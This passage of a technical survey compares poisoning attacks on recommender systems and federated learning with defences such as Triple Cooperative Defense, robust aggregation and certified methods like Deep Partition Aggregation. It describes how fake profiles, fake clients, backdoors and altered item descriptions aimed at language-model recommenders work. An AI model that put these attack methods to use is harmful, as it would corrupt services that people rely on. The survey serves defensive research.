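The attacker also has to give up some stealth to make the attack more effective. Leg-UP put the target item in more users' top ten than AUSH did in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset and victim model, but it was easier to detect on two of the three datasets. Removing Leg-UP's discriminator usually made the attack more effective, but it also raised the share of its fake profiles that the detector found on ML-100K from 36% to 46%.

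A detector designed for AUSH might do much better. Every AUSH profile copies its filler ratings from a real account, so on ML-100K a defender could search for pairs of accounts that agree exactly on about 90 films. An attacker who expected this could alter some of the copied ratings, but that would make the profile less realistic.

### Learning from displayed recommendations

An attacker who can't see other users' ratings can still open accounts and see what the system recommends to those accounts. PoisonRec and CopyAttack both learn from this feedback. *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduces CopyAttack, which is designed to take real profiles from one site and recreate them on another. The two sites must have many items in common, as two film sites would.

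Before the attack, the attacker opens a group of ordinary-looking accounts on the target site. A program then selects a profile from the source site, shortens it to the part around the target item, and creates a new account with that history. It then checks the recommendations to the accounts opened earlier. The reward is the share of those accounts whose top recommendations include the target item, and the program uses it to improve its next selection. The attack ends when it has promoted the target successfully or used up its budget of copied profiles.

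CopyAttack first arranges the source profiles in a tree, with similar profiles on the same branch, because trying thousands of them individually would require too many checks. With 10,000 profiles and ten branches at each level, it makes four choices among ten options instead of one choice among 10,000. Fan and colleagues report that CopyAttack promoted items in tests on two real-world datasets.

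CopyAttack is black-box with respect to the target system, but the attacker has a large collection of real behaviour from elsewhere. This data would fall under instances in the FAIL model, but is not reflected in the label "black-box". The attacker's access to it matters for defence because keeping the target site's ratings secret won't stop someone who can get similar ratings from a rival site.

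Each copied profile records genuine behaviour, so examining profiles individually gives little evidence of an attack. The copied profiles may be easier to detect as a group because they all contain the target item. The accounts the attacker uses to check recommendations may also reveal the attack.

These attacks also have practical limits. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and can be unstable. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) lists the size of real datasets, long training times and restricted access as obstacles. It lets the attacker practise on a simulated recommender, a kind of surrogate model.

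### Training that tolerates fake profiles

If a fake profile is nearly identical to a real one, a defender may do better to limit its influence than to try to detect it. One method is adversarial training, in which the defender repeatedly makes small, harmful changes to the model's parameters and trains the model to perform well despite them. However, fake users can change a model in ways that don't resemble small parameter changes. In adversarial poisoning training, the defender therefore adds invented users to the data during training, with ratings chosen to reduce the model's overall error, to counteract the attacker's fake users.

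Another method trains a detector and a recommender together. GraphRfi, a system of this kind, uses the detector's current estimate $q_u$ of the probability that user $u$ is honest as a weight in the recommender's loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}} q_u\,\big(r_{u,i}-f(u,i;\theta)\big)^2.$$

Like Williams's scaled-down similarities, this reduces a suspicious user's influence without deleting the profile. The detector also uses the recommender's prediction errors, because a user whose ratings are predicted badly is more likely to be fake. Joint training still depends partly on recognising fakes, so an AUSH profile that the detector classifies as honest would receive a high $q_u$ and keep most of its influence.

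### Cooperative training of three models

Wang and colleagues propose Triple Cooperative Defense (TCD), which trains three matrix-factorisation models at once and makes no judgement about individual users. In each round, the defender compares two models' predictions for items that users haven't rated. If both predictions round to the same number of stars, the third model trains on that number as if it were a real rating. Each model takes a turn as the third.

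The reasoning is that fake ratings have so much influence because real ones are scarce. ML-100K has 100,000 ratings and almost 1.5 million unrated user-item pairs, so the extra ratings could outnumber the real ones by nearly 15 to one.

Wang and colleagues tested TCD against eight attacks, each of which added fake profiles equal to 3% of the number of users. The attacker knew the algorithm and 40% of the ratings. The table gives results for five learned attacks on items with fewer than five ratings. TNA selects influential users, and DL is the attack designed for neural networks. Each cell shows the percentage of users with the target item in their top 50 recommendations, first without a defence and then with TCD. ML-1M is a MovieLens dataset with 6,040 users.

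| Attack | FilmTrust | ML-100K | ML-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUSH | 4 → 0.5 | 28 → 0.1 | 98 → 3 |
| TNA | 66 → 6 | 41 → 0.2 | 95 → 3 |
| DL | 6 → 1 | 83 → 0.3 | 97 → 14 |
| CoAttack | 44 → 1 | 90 → 0.1 | 99 → 80 |
| GCoAttack | 73 → 4 | 99 → 0.7 | 99.8 → 86 |

(A second table in the paper gives 99% instead of 90% for CoAttack on ML-100K without a defence.)

Wang and colleagues designed CoAttack and GCoAttack. DL creates fake profiles one at a time and retrains the model for each, which would take about 181 rounds of training on ML-1M. CoAttack optimises all the profiles in a single round. It trains a model on the sum of the ordinary loss and the attacker's loss, then gives each fake user the items that this model predicts the user would rate highest. This simplifies the two-level problem, because the model is trained partly on the attacker's loss, whereas the real victim is trained only on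 the ordinary loss. GCoAttack does the same against models trained with TCD, so it is an adaptive attack.

TCD was very effective on the two smaller datasets, even against GCoAttack. On ML-1M, it stopped most of the older attacks but left CoAttack and GCoAttack largely intact. When the targets were random items instead of unpopular ones, TCD made both attacks more effective. CoAttack reached 36% of users and GCoAttack 37%, compared with at most 25% and 30% without a defence. Wang and colleagues report that TCD reduced the effect of attacks by over 82% on average for unpopular items, but these failures are not visible in that average.

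One possible explanation is that the three models may make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement poor evidence. All three have the same design and start from the same poisoned ratings. If an attack misleads them all in the same way, they will agree on high ratings for the target, and TCD will add those ratings to the training data. To save time, the defender also used only 20% of the agreed ratings on ML-1M, which may have weakened the protection.

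Ordinary adversarial training did badly in the same tests. On ML-100K, TNA reached 52% of users with this defence and 41% without it. Adversarial training also tended to make recommendations less accurate, while TCD made them more accurate. After an average attack on ML-100K, a held-out item the user liked appeared in the top 50 for 23% of users with no defence, 22% with adversarial training and 32% with TCD.

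### Recommenders built on language models

A recommender built on a language model can read item titles and descriptions, so sellers can influence it without fake accounts. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* mentions attackers who change key phrases in news headlines so that misinformation reaches particular groups, and notes that earlier surveys didn't cover attacks on recommenders that use large language models.

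The classification of such an attack depends on when the model reads the text. If the developer trains the model on the altered description, the attack is targeted data poisoning. Nguyen and colleagues list fake images but not fake text among the attacker's capabilities, so their taxonomy would need another entry. If the model reads the description only when it ranks items, the attack is evasion, and sanitising the training data won't help. A single edit could serve as both attacks if the developer later retrains on the site's current descriptions. Features such as RDMA are irrelevant in either case, because the attack needs no fake ratings.

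A language model's general knowledge of how people behave might also help a defender judge whether a purchase history is plausible. Deleting implausible profiles would be sanitisation, while giving them less weight would be robust training. This approach could work without labelled examples from the site, but it would probably be weakest against AUSH and CopyAttack, whose profiles largely consist of real people's behaviour.

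### Small datasets and uninformed attackers

A common objection to this research is that most experiments use small public datasets. An attack size of 3% means 181 accounts on ML-1M but 300,000 on a commercial site with ten million users.

Measuring an attack's size as a percentage of users may exaggerate its difficulty, however. According to the matrix-factorisation formula, a fake rating's influence on an item depends on how many people rated that item, not on the total number of users. On a site of any size, 181 fake ratings could overwhelm the four honest ratings of a new product, although a larger catalogue also means more competition for places in the top 50. Some experiments also exclude the users who are easiest to attack. Li and colleagues kept only users who had rated at least 20 films, and Lin and colleagues removed users with few ratings because they are too vulnerable.

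Small datasets can also make learned attacks look more important than they are. Without a defence, the average attack from 2004 put unpopular items in the top 50 for 95% of ML-1M users, so learned attacks had little room to do better. On the smaller FilmTrust dataset, the average attack reached only 0.2% of users, while the learned attack GCoAttack reached 73%.

The other objection is that attackers in most tests don't know the defence. GCoAttack, which adapts to the defence, partly addresses this. TCD appeared to withstand it on FilmTrust and ML-100K, but not on ML-1M. CoAttack also got past TCD on ML-1M without knowledge of the defence, so an adaptive attack on a small dataset can be a weaker test than an ordinary attack on a larger one.

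## Federated learning: which attackers are realistic

Sanitisation requires the operator to see the training data. In federated learning, the data stays on the devices or in the institutions that collected it, and the operator receives only changes to the model. Google's Gboard keyboard uses this method to predict the next word, Apple's Siri to recognise speech, and the Chinese bank WeBank to predict credit risk. Each participating device or institution is called a client.

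### Averaging the clients' updates

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some clients and sends them the current parameters $\theta_t$. Each client trains on its own data for a few passes and returns an update $\Delta_k$, the difference between its new parameters and $\theta_t$. In federated averaging, the standard method, the server then computes

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k,$$

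where $w_k$ is client $k$'s share of the training examples used in that round.

An attacker who poisons a client's data still relies on the client's ordinary software to compute the update. A model-poisoning attacker controls that software and can send any numbers. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no training data can produce a gradient of 1,000, but a model-poisoning attacker can write that value into the update.

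Suppose a model has one parameter and ten clients with equal amounts of data. Nine honest clients send an update of +1 and a malicious one sends −100. The average is −9.1, so one client has reversed the direction of training. Norm clipping, also called norm-bounding, limits this by shrinking any update longer than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\Delta_k'=\Delta_k\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\right).$$

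With $\tau=2$, the −100 becomes −2 and the average is +0.7, so training is slower but still moves in the right direction. Clipping limits each client's influence but not the number of malicious clients. With four of them, the average would be −0.2.

Clipping is one form of robust aggregation, in which the server replaces the plain average with a rule that is harder to manipulate. The table compares five rules. The accuracy figures are for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attack, and the last column shows how computation grows with the number of updates $n$ and their length $d$.

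| Rule | What the server does | Result in the example | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Averages all updates | −9.1 | 86.6% | $d$ |
| Norm clipping | Shortens long updates, then averages | +0.7 | 86.6% | $d$ |
| Median | Takes the median of each parameter's changes | +1 | 84.2% | $dn\log n$ |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter, then averages | +1 | 86.6% | $dn\log n$ |
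| Multi-Krum | Averages only updates that lie close to many others | +1 | 86.2% | $dn^2$ |

The last two rules need an estimate of how many updates are malicious. All the robust rules also require the server to examine individual updates. This conflicts with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects clients' privacy by revealing only the combined update.

### Eight attackers, two of them practical

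Shejwalkar and colleagues build on earlier classifications, including that of Barreno and colleagues, and describe attackers along three dimensions.

| Dimension | Attribute | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Security violation | Integrity or availability |
| | Inputs affected | A chosen set or nearly all |
| | Wrong output | One particular class or any |
| Knowledge | The shared model | White-box, or "nobox", with no view of its parameters or outputs |
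| | Honest data | All clients' data, or only the data on compromised clients |
| Capability | Access to the client | Changes its updates, or only its data |
| | Frequency | Once before training ("offline"), or repeatedly and adaptively ("online") |

Shejwalkar and colleagues concentrate on indiscriminate availability attacks. They point out that a small loss of accuracy may go unnoticed for a long time, although NIST's taxonomy treats these attacks as the easiest to notice. A company whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

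They also assume that the attacker sees only the data on compromised clients, since access to every client's data is implausible. Three choices remain, each with two options, which gives eight possible attackers.

| Changes | Sees the model | Frequency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | No | Once or repeatedly | Contradictory, because control of the software reveals the model |
| Updates | Yes | Once | Pointless, because the same attacker could do more damage by continuing |
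| Updates | Yes | Repeatedly | Practical |
| Data | No | Once | Practical |
| Data | No | Repeatedly | Impractical, because the attacker can't adapt to a model they can't see |
| Data | Yes | Once or repeatedly | Pointless, because the same attacker could change the updates directly |

This taxonomy discards six of its eight threats and narrows the other two according to how many clients an attacker could realistically control. Most taxonomies of poisoning only list threats.

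| | Earlier research | Realistic, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised clients, data poisoning | 20–50% | At most 0.1% |
| Compromised clients, model poisoning | 20–50% | At most 0.01% |
| Total clients | 50–100 | Thousands to billions of devices, or 2–100 institutions |
| Clients chosen per round | All | A small fraction of devices, or all institutions |

Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. Buying a device and breaking its protections costs about \$25. An attacker could instead rent hijacked devices, but would have to evade anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone who controlled that many phones could probably make more money from stolen passwords or ransomware. The realistic limit on the share of compromised clients is lower for model poisoning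 than for data poisoning, because an attacker must break into a device to change its updates but not to change its data.

The limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of compromised devices. They still allow large attacks. On Gboard, 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, which would cost \$2.5 million at \$25 each.

### Results at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 34,000 clients with handwritten characters (FEMNIST), 1,000 with CIFAR-10 photographs and 5,000 with shopping records (Purchase). The server chose 25 or 50 clients per round. The data-poisoning attacker flipped labels and added noisy copies to increase the amount of poisoned data. The model-poisoning attacker trained the model to make more errors, then scaled the update to do as much damage as possible under the aggregation rule. The researchers measured an attack's impact by how much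 it lowered the best accuracy the model reached in any round.

The table shows that best accuracy, in per cent, when the server used the plain average.

| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but these figures only weakly support that. They show model poisoning lowering accuracy on FEMNIST by about ten points and data poisoning by about two, but elsewhere the paper gives these drops as about two and five points. For CIFAR-10 and Purchase, 0.01% of the clients is less than one client, so the last column can't represent a real group of compromised devices for those datasets.

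They attribute the robustness to the random choice of clients, which leaves most rounds without an attacker. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients compromised, about one round in 200 includes a compromised client. But they note that real systems may choose up to 5,000 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients were still compromised, about 39% of those rounds would include at least one, and a single huge update is enough to ruin a plain average. In their tests, model poisoning of the plain average became more effective as the number of clients per round grew.

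The evidence for simple defences is better. With norm clipping, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, no attack using a realistic share of compromised clients reduced accuracy by more than about one point on any dataset. Even with 1% of clients compromised, most reductions were below one point. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending malicious updates, accuracy fell by less than five points with clipping and did not fall with the other two rules. Clipping did as well as the rules that need more computation in most tests, and better than trimmed mean on FEMNIST when 10% of clients were compromised.

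Limiting how much data each client may use was also effective against data poisoning. The server can't see how much data a client has, but the client's software can enforce the limit, and a data-poisoning attacker doesn't control that software.

Cao and Gong (2022) object in *MPAF* that security depends on the worst case. A compromised client can do serious damage if the server chooses it near the end of training, even if that is unlikely. A measure based on the best round would miss this damage. An operator could avoid much of it by testing the model after each round and keeping the best version, but this requires reliable test data.

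### Fake clients at a dollar each

The 0.01% limit applies to genuine devices that an attacker has taken over. Cao and Gong's attacker instead runs imaginary phones on an ordinary computer, using free Android emulators. These fake clients have no real data, but the server sends them the current model whenever it chooses them. The attacker picks a useless model $\theta'$, for example one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

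$$\Delta=\lambda(\theta'-\theta_t),$$

where $\lambda$ is a large number. The fakes pull the shared model towards the same useless one in every round, whereas updates made of random noise partly cancel out over time.

In simulations with 1,000 genuine clients, adding 1% as many fake clients reduced accuracy under plain averaging to the level of random guessing on all three datasets. With 10%, the attack lowered trimmed mean's accuracy on Purchase by 32 points, even though the server was given the number of fakes. Random noise and a simpler attack lowered it by at most four points. Trimmed mean combined with clipping still reached at most 68% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under attack, compared with 85% without an attack or clipping.

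Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded this attacker by assuming that production systems keep fake clients out. In their view, a provider that can't do this should fix its registration checks before using federated learning. The disagreement is therefore mainly about who can join, not how the server combines updates.

Researchers also disagree about particular systems. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) gives next-word prediction on Android as an example of a system that an attacker could fill with emulated phones. In *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr consider large numbers of fake devices impossible on Gboard and Siri, but plausible on apps built with less secure third-party software. Simulations can't settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how well each company checks devices.

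Mozaffari and colleagues also describe a hybrid attacker, who compromises a few genuine clients and uses their data to train an image generator. The generator supplies realistic data for many fake clients, which makes their malicious updates more effective. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when about 20% of the clients were malicious and the server aggregated updates using the median.

| Attacker | Compromised clients | Fake clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy after attack |
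|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 0 | 251 | \$251 | 32.8% |
| Hybrid | 5 | 244 | \$500 | 11.5% |
| Compromised | 200 | 0 | \$20,000 | 10.6% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so the hybrid attack did almost as much damage as the compromised-client attack for a fortieth of the price. The prices assume that a hijacked device costs \$1 and that one in 100 has the target app. They would be very different for a well-protected phone, but the comparison shows that a limit on compromised clients alone can miss a cheap attack. Houmansadr worked on both this paper and *Back to the Drawing Board*.

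The effectiveness of newer aggregation rules also depends on the share of malicious clients. *XFED* (2026) describes an attack in which malicious clients do not collude. Under SignGuard, one such rule, the attack reduced accuracy by 22 points when 5% of clients were malicious and by 73 points when 20% were.

### Backdoors with few participants

The main conclusion of Shejwalkar and colleagues concerns overall accuracy and does not cover backdoors. They acknowledge that label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, although it barely affects overall accuracy. They also cite an attack on plain averaging in which a single malicious client made the model misclassify one chosen example every time. Such attacks probably need fewer malicious clients because honest clients have little data that would correct a mistake on a rare input.

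Many backdoor experiments have the opposite problem of assuming that the attacker takes part in every round. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the server chooses ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control about 70 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four places in a round. They tested six backdoor attacks with random selection, 1–10% malicious clients, and clients that differed in data, computing power and connection quality. The server used plain averaging without a defence. They measured success over the last tenth of the training rounds, since an attack that works in the final round may have failed in the one before.

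Several attacks that had worked almost everywhere under ideal conditions became unreliable. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, one attack remained consistently effective, while three others succeeded much less often. On Purchase100, one attack often succeeded at a particular share of malicious clients, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at the same share, so an operator would probably notice. More malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. Several attacks still succeeded often on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

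These results weaken the claim that backdoors are easy to plant, but not the claim that they are a real threat. "Realistic" also means something different here. With 100 clients, one compromised client is 1% of the total, 100 times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. If 10% of clients were compromised, at least one would take part in about two-thirds of the rounds. The study is therefore better evidence about small systems than about Gboard.

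Chen and colleagues also list the protections that 14 federated-learning platforms offer. They found robust aggregation in only three, so a defence that is sufficient in experiments may not be available on a given platform.

### Small federations of institutions

Federations of hospitals or banks, which researchers call "cross-silo", usually have at most 100 members, and all of them take part in every round, so random selection gives no protection. In a federation of ten hospitals, one malicious member is 10% of the clients, and under plain averaging it could ruin the model in any round.

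Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider model poisoning impractical here. The members have contracts and professionally maintained systems, and an attacker would need lasting control of one of those systems, which is harder than a brief theft of data. A member that attacked the others would risk legal action. This argument about likelihood is reasonable, but relying on it makes the federation depend on every member's security. Nor is it a reason to omit clipping, which takes little computation and did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10.

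For data poisoning, they simulated 50 institutions whose own users supplied some of the data. The attacks had almost no effect, whether the malicious users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. They assumed the institutions did not inspect the data, which favours the attacker, but left clean-label attacks to future work. The result is also weak evidence about a federation of three or four members, where one poisoned dataset could make up a large part of the total.

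### Federated recommender systems

In a federated recommender, each user's ratings and list of numbers $a_u$ stay on that user's device. The server keeps the items' lists $b_i$, and the devices send it gradients to update them. Attacks that need other users' ratings, including many learned attacks on centralised systems, therefore do not work directly.

*PipAttack* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gets around this by exploiting popularity. Recommenders tend to favour popular items, and the lists $b_i$ for popular items become similar during training. The attacker's clients send gradients that move the target's list towards those of popular items and raise the target's predicted score, but stay close to normal gradients. The attacker needs to know which items are popular, but shops often reveal this.

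*FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) estimates users' private lists from public behaviour such as likes, follows and comments. The attacker then calculates which gradients would promote the target to those users, within limits on the size of each gradient and the number of items it changes. Rong and colleagues report that the attack remained highly effective with 3% malicious users and 1% of interactions public. They say that PipAttack needs 10% malicious users, which they consider impractical, and that it noticeably reduces accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe PipAttack as stealthy.

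Later researchers have tried to reduce what the attacker must know. According to *DARTS* (2025), earlier targeted attacks often relied on information such as a tenth of the training data or a popularity ranking. The attacker in *DARTS* has only the data on a few malicious clients.

Both shares are unrealistic by the standard of Shejwalkar and colleagues. Even 3% is 300 times their limit for model poisoning, and would mean 30,000 malicious clients on a service with a million users. But that limit reflects the cost of breaking into other people's phones, and someone attacking a recommender may only need to open accounts and run altered software on their own machines. *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of attacker. The motive is also clearer than it is for ruining a keyboard's predictions, because sellers already pay for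 fake ratings.

In federated learning, an attack on one item competes only with the honest clients that send a correction for that item in the same round, so it doesn't have to outweigh all users. The same is true of fake ratings in a centralised system. For a new product, the honest clients are its few buyers and any clients whose software happened to pick it as an example of something the user had not chosen. A small group of attackers could outnumber them, but only in rounds when the server selects enough of the group.

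The evidence that simple defences suffice doesn't carry over either. *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (2023) lists the median and trimmed mean as defences that guarantee the model's convergence, but a model can converge and still promote the attacker's product. The median can also prevent learning. Most clients send no correction for any particular product, so if the server counts missing corrections as zeros, the median correction is zero for all but the most popular products. This would block the attack, but the system would learn almost nothing about niche products. Ignoring the missing corrections would restore learning, but attackers might then be the majority of clients sending corrections for a new product.

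## Certified defences: turning an attack budget into a guarantee

Clipping and trimmed mean did well in simulations of federated learning, but a new attack could still defeat them, just as Koh and colleagues' new attacks defeated sanitisers. A certificate covers every attack within its budget, including those not yet invented.

### The threat model as part of a theorem

Let $D$ be the training data that the defender holds, $f(D,x)$ the class that a model trained on $D$ gives to an input $x$, and $d$ a measure of the distance between two datasets. A certificate for $x$ with budget $B$ is a proof that

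$$f(D',x)=f(D,x)\quad\text{for every } D' \text{ with } d(D,D')\le B.$$

In the general two-level formulation of poisoning, any attack gives a lower bound on what the attacker can achieve, and a certificate gives an upper bound.

The attacker's budget is $B$, the goal is to change the prediction for $x$, and the distance $d$ describes what the attacker controls. The attacker's knowledge doesn't appear in the guarantee, because "every $D'$" includes the dataset that an attacker with complete information would choose. Keeping features secret, which worked well against StingRay, therefore doesn't strengthen a certificate.

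The guarantee also applies when the data is already poisoned. The defender then holds the poisoned set, and the honest set is one of the $D'$ within distance $B$, so the certificate shows that the model gives the same answer it would have given without the attack. That answer can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate for the given budget.

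Choosing a distance amounts to choosing a class of attacks.

| What the distance counts | Attacks it covers | What the defender can trust |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions and deletions | Any change to the data; an altered image or flipped label counts as two | Nothing in particular |
| Label flips | Wrong labels on existing examples | The examples themselves |
| Examples with bounded changes | Slight alterations, including clean-label attacks | The number of examples and roughly what each contains |
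| Fake users | Fake profiles with any ratings | Every honest user's ratings |

The choice of measure affects both which attacks a certificate covers and how large a budget the same attack needs. Flipping ten labels is a distance of 20 on the first measure and 10 on the second. A certificate against label flips gives no protection against feature collision, which does not change labels.

### Bounding the loss after sanitisation

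One of the first certificates for poisoning concerned a model's overall loss instead of single predictions. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) considers a defender who discards every example outside an acceptable region $F$ and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker sees all $n$ honest examples and adds $\varepsilon n$ malicious ones, which must lie inside $F$ to have any effect.

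The argument has three steps:

1. Replace the loss on future inputs with the loss on the honest training data. The two are close if the dataset is large and the model is suitably regularised.
2. Add the loss on the malicious examples. No example has a negative loss, so the total can only be larger.
3. Assume that discarding honest examples outside $F$ hardly changes the model.

The victim chooses the parameters that minimise this total, and the attacker chooses the malicious data $D_M$ that makes the minimum as large as possible. With $\ell(z,\theta)$ as the loss on a single example $z$, the result satisfies

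$$\max_{D_M\subseteq F}\ \min_\theta\ \frac1n L(D\cup D_M,\theta)\ \le\ \min_\theta\Big[\frac1n L(D,\theta)+\varepsilon\max_{z\in F}\ell(z,\theta)\Big].$$

On the right-hand side, the attacker moves second, and knowing the model can only help the attacker. This side is also much easier to calculate, because the best response to a known model is many copies of the single worst example in $F$. An algorithm repeatedly finds that example and adjusts the model to fit it better. Each round produces a valid upper bound, and the examples found form a real attack. If the loss is convex and the filter is fixed, the gap between the upper bound and the loss this attack causes shrinks as the dataset grows.

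Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a filter that combined the L2 and slab rules and used the true average of each class. On handwritten ones and sevens, they certified an error of at most 7% when the attacker added poisoned examples equal to 30% of the honest ones. On photographs of dogs and fish, the bound was 10%. The strongest attack they found reached only 4% error on either dataset. Film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 3% poisoned examples raised the error from 12% to 23%, because the model used 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant, which left the attacker plenty of room inside $F$.

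No real defender knows the true averages, so Steinhardt and colleagues also tested a filter that estimated them from the poisoned data. They could still certify both image datasets against 5% poisoned data. At 30%, the attacker moved the averages far enough to get very damaging examples past the filter, and the error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish.

The bound depends on the approximations in steps 1 and 3, and calculating it requires clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not for guaranteeing the performance of a deployed model. The proof also requires a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks.

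### Deep Partition Aggregation

To certify neural networks, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, changed how the defender trains. Their method, DPA, has three steps:

1. Apply a hash function to each training example to assign it to one of $k$ parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
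3. Give each new input to all $k$ models and let them vote. If two classes tie, the one with the lower number wins.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples by their position in a list, a single insertion at the top would shift all the others and could change every part. With the hash, an insertion or deletion changes only one part. Training must also be deterministic, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed.

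Suppose that class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes and another class $c'$ gets $n_{c'}$. Each insertion or deletion affects one model, so it changes at most one vote. The worst case is a vote that moves from $c$ to $c'$, which shortens the lead by two. After $B$ changes, the lead is still at least $n_c-n_{c'}-2B$. Class $c$ keeps winning if this is at least 0, or at least 1 if $c'$ wins ties. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

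$$B\le\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\,(n_{c'}+t_{c'})}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if $c'$ wins ties against $c$ and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

For example, suppose that 50 models trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images vote 33 to 17 for "frog" over "aeroplane".

| Insertions or deletions | Worst possible vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33–17 | Frog |
| 7 | 26–24 | Frog |
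| 8 | 25–25 | Depends on the tie rule |
| 9 | 24–26 | Aeroplane |

The certificate covers eight insertions or deletions if ties go to "frog" and seven if they go to "aeroplane". Eight is 0.016% of the training images. That covers only four altered images, because the original and altered versions of an image can fall into different parts and so affect two models. Even a unanimous vote could withstand at most 25 insertions or deletions, half the number of models.

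The proof also covers backdoors, because an input with a trigger is just another $x$, and each poisoned example can still change only one vote on it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained on unpoisoned data, since that would be an evasion attack.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

In the next table, the last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions for which the certified accuracy is at least 50%.

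| Data | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| | | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| | | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| | | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
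| | | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models raises the largest possible certificate but leaves each model less training data. On digits, which are easy to learn, the vote of 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each is still accurate. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the certificate, and with 1,000 models the vote is wrong more than half the time.

Even the best CIFAR-10 result comes with a large loss of accuracy. Han and colleagues tested undefended networks that were about 95% accurate, 25 percentage points above the vote of 50 models, although part of the gap may come from a difference in network type.

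Levine and Feizi also built a version for label flips only. Because the attacker can't change the images, every model can learn features from all of them, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and half the test images had a correct prediction certified against 392 flips. The general version's guarantee against nine insertions or deletions covers only four flips. Restricting the class of attack increased the certificate almost a hundredfold and also improved accuracy. A company could rely on this guarantee if it took its own photographs and paid strangers to label them, but not if it collected the images from the web.

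The restriction helped even more with handwritten ones and sevens. An algorithm sorted the 13,007 images into two clusters without using the labels, which were then needed only to identify which cluster represented which digit. The result was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels.

### Stronger proofs from the same data

DPA's proof assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a model. Later methods obtain larger certificates by checking how much damage an example can actually do.

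*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, which lets each example contribute to $d$ models. The defender hashes the data into $kd$ small parts and trains $kd$ models, each on $d$ of the parts. A poisoned example can then affect more models than in DPA, but some of them already vote for the winner's rival and can't do any more harm. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of the $d$ affected models that vote for the winner and its rival. On a scale where each poisoned example reduces the winner's guaranteed lead by 2 under DPA, the reduction under Finite Aggregation is $1+a-b$, which is 1.3 when $a=0.6$ and $b=0.3$.

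DPA certified correct predictions for more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20. Finite Aggregation improved on DPA modestly. Wang and colleagues report that it raised certified accuracy by at most 3.05 points on digits, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs, with no loss of ordinary accuracy, but it requires training $d$ times as many models. *Run-Off Election* (2023) instead adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes, and reports higher certified accuracy than either method.

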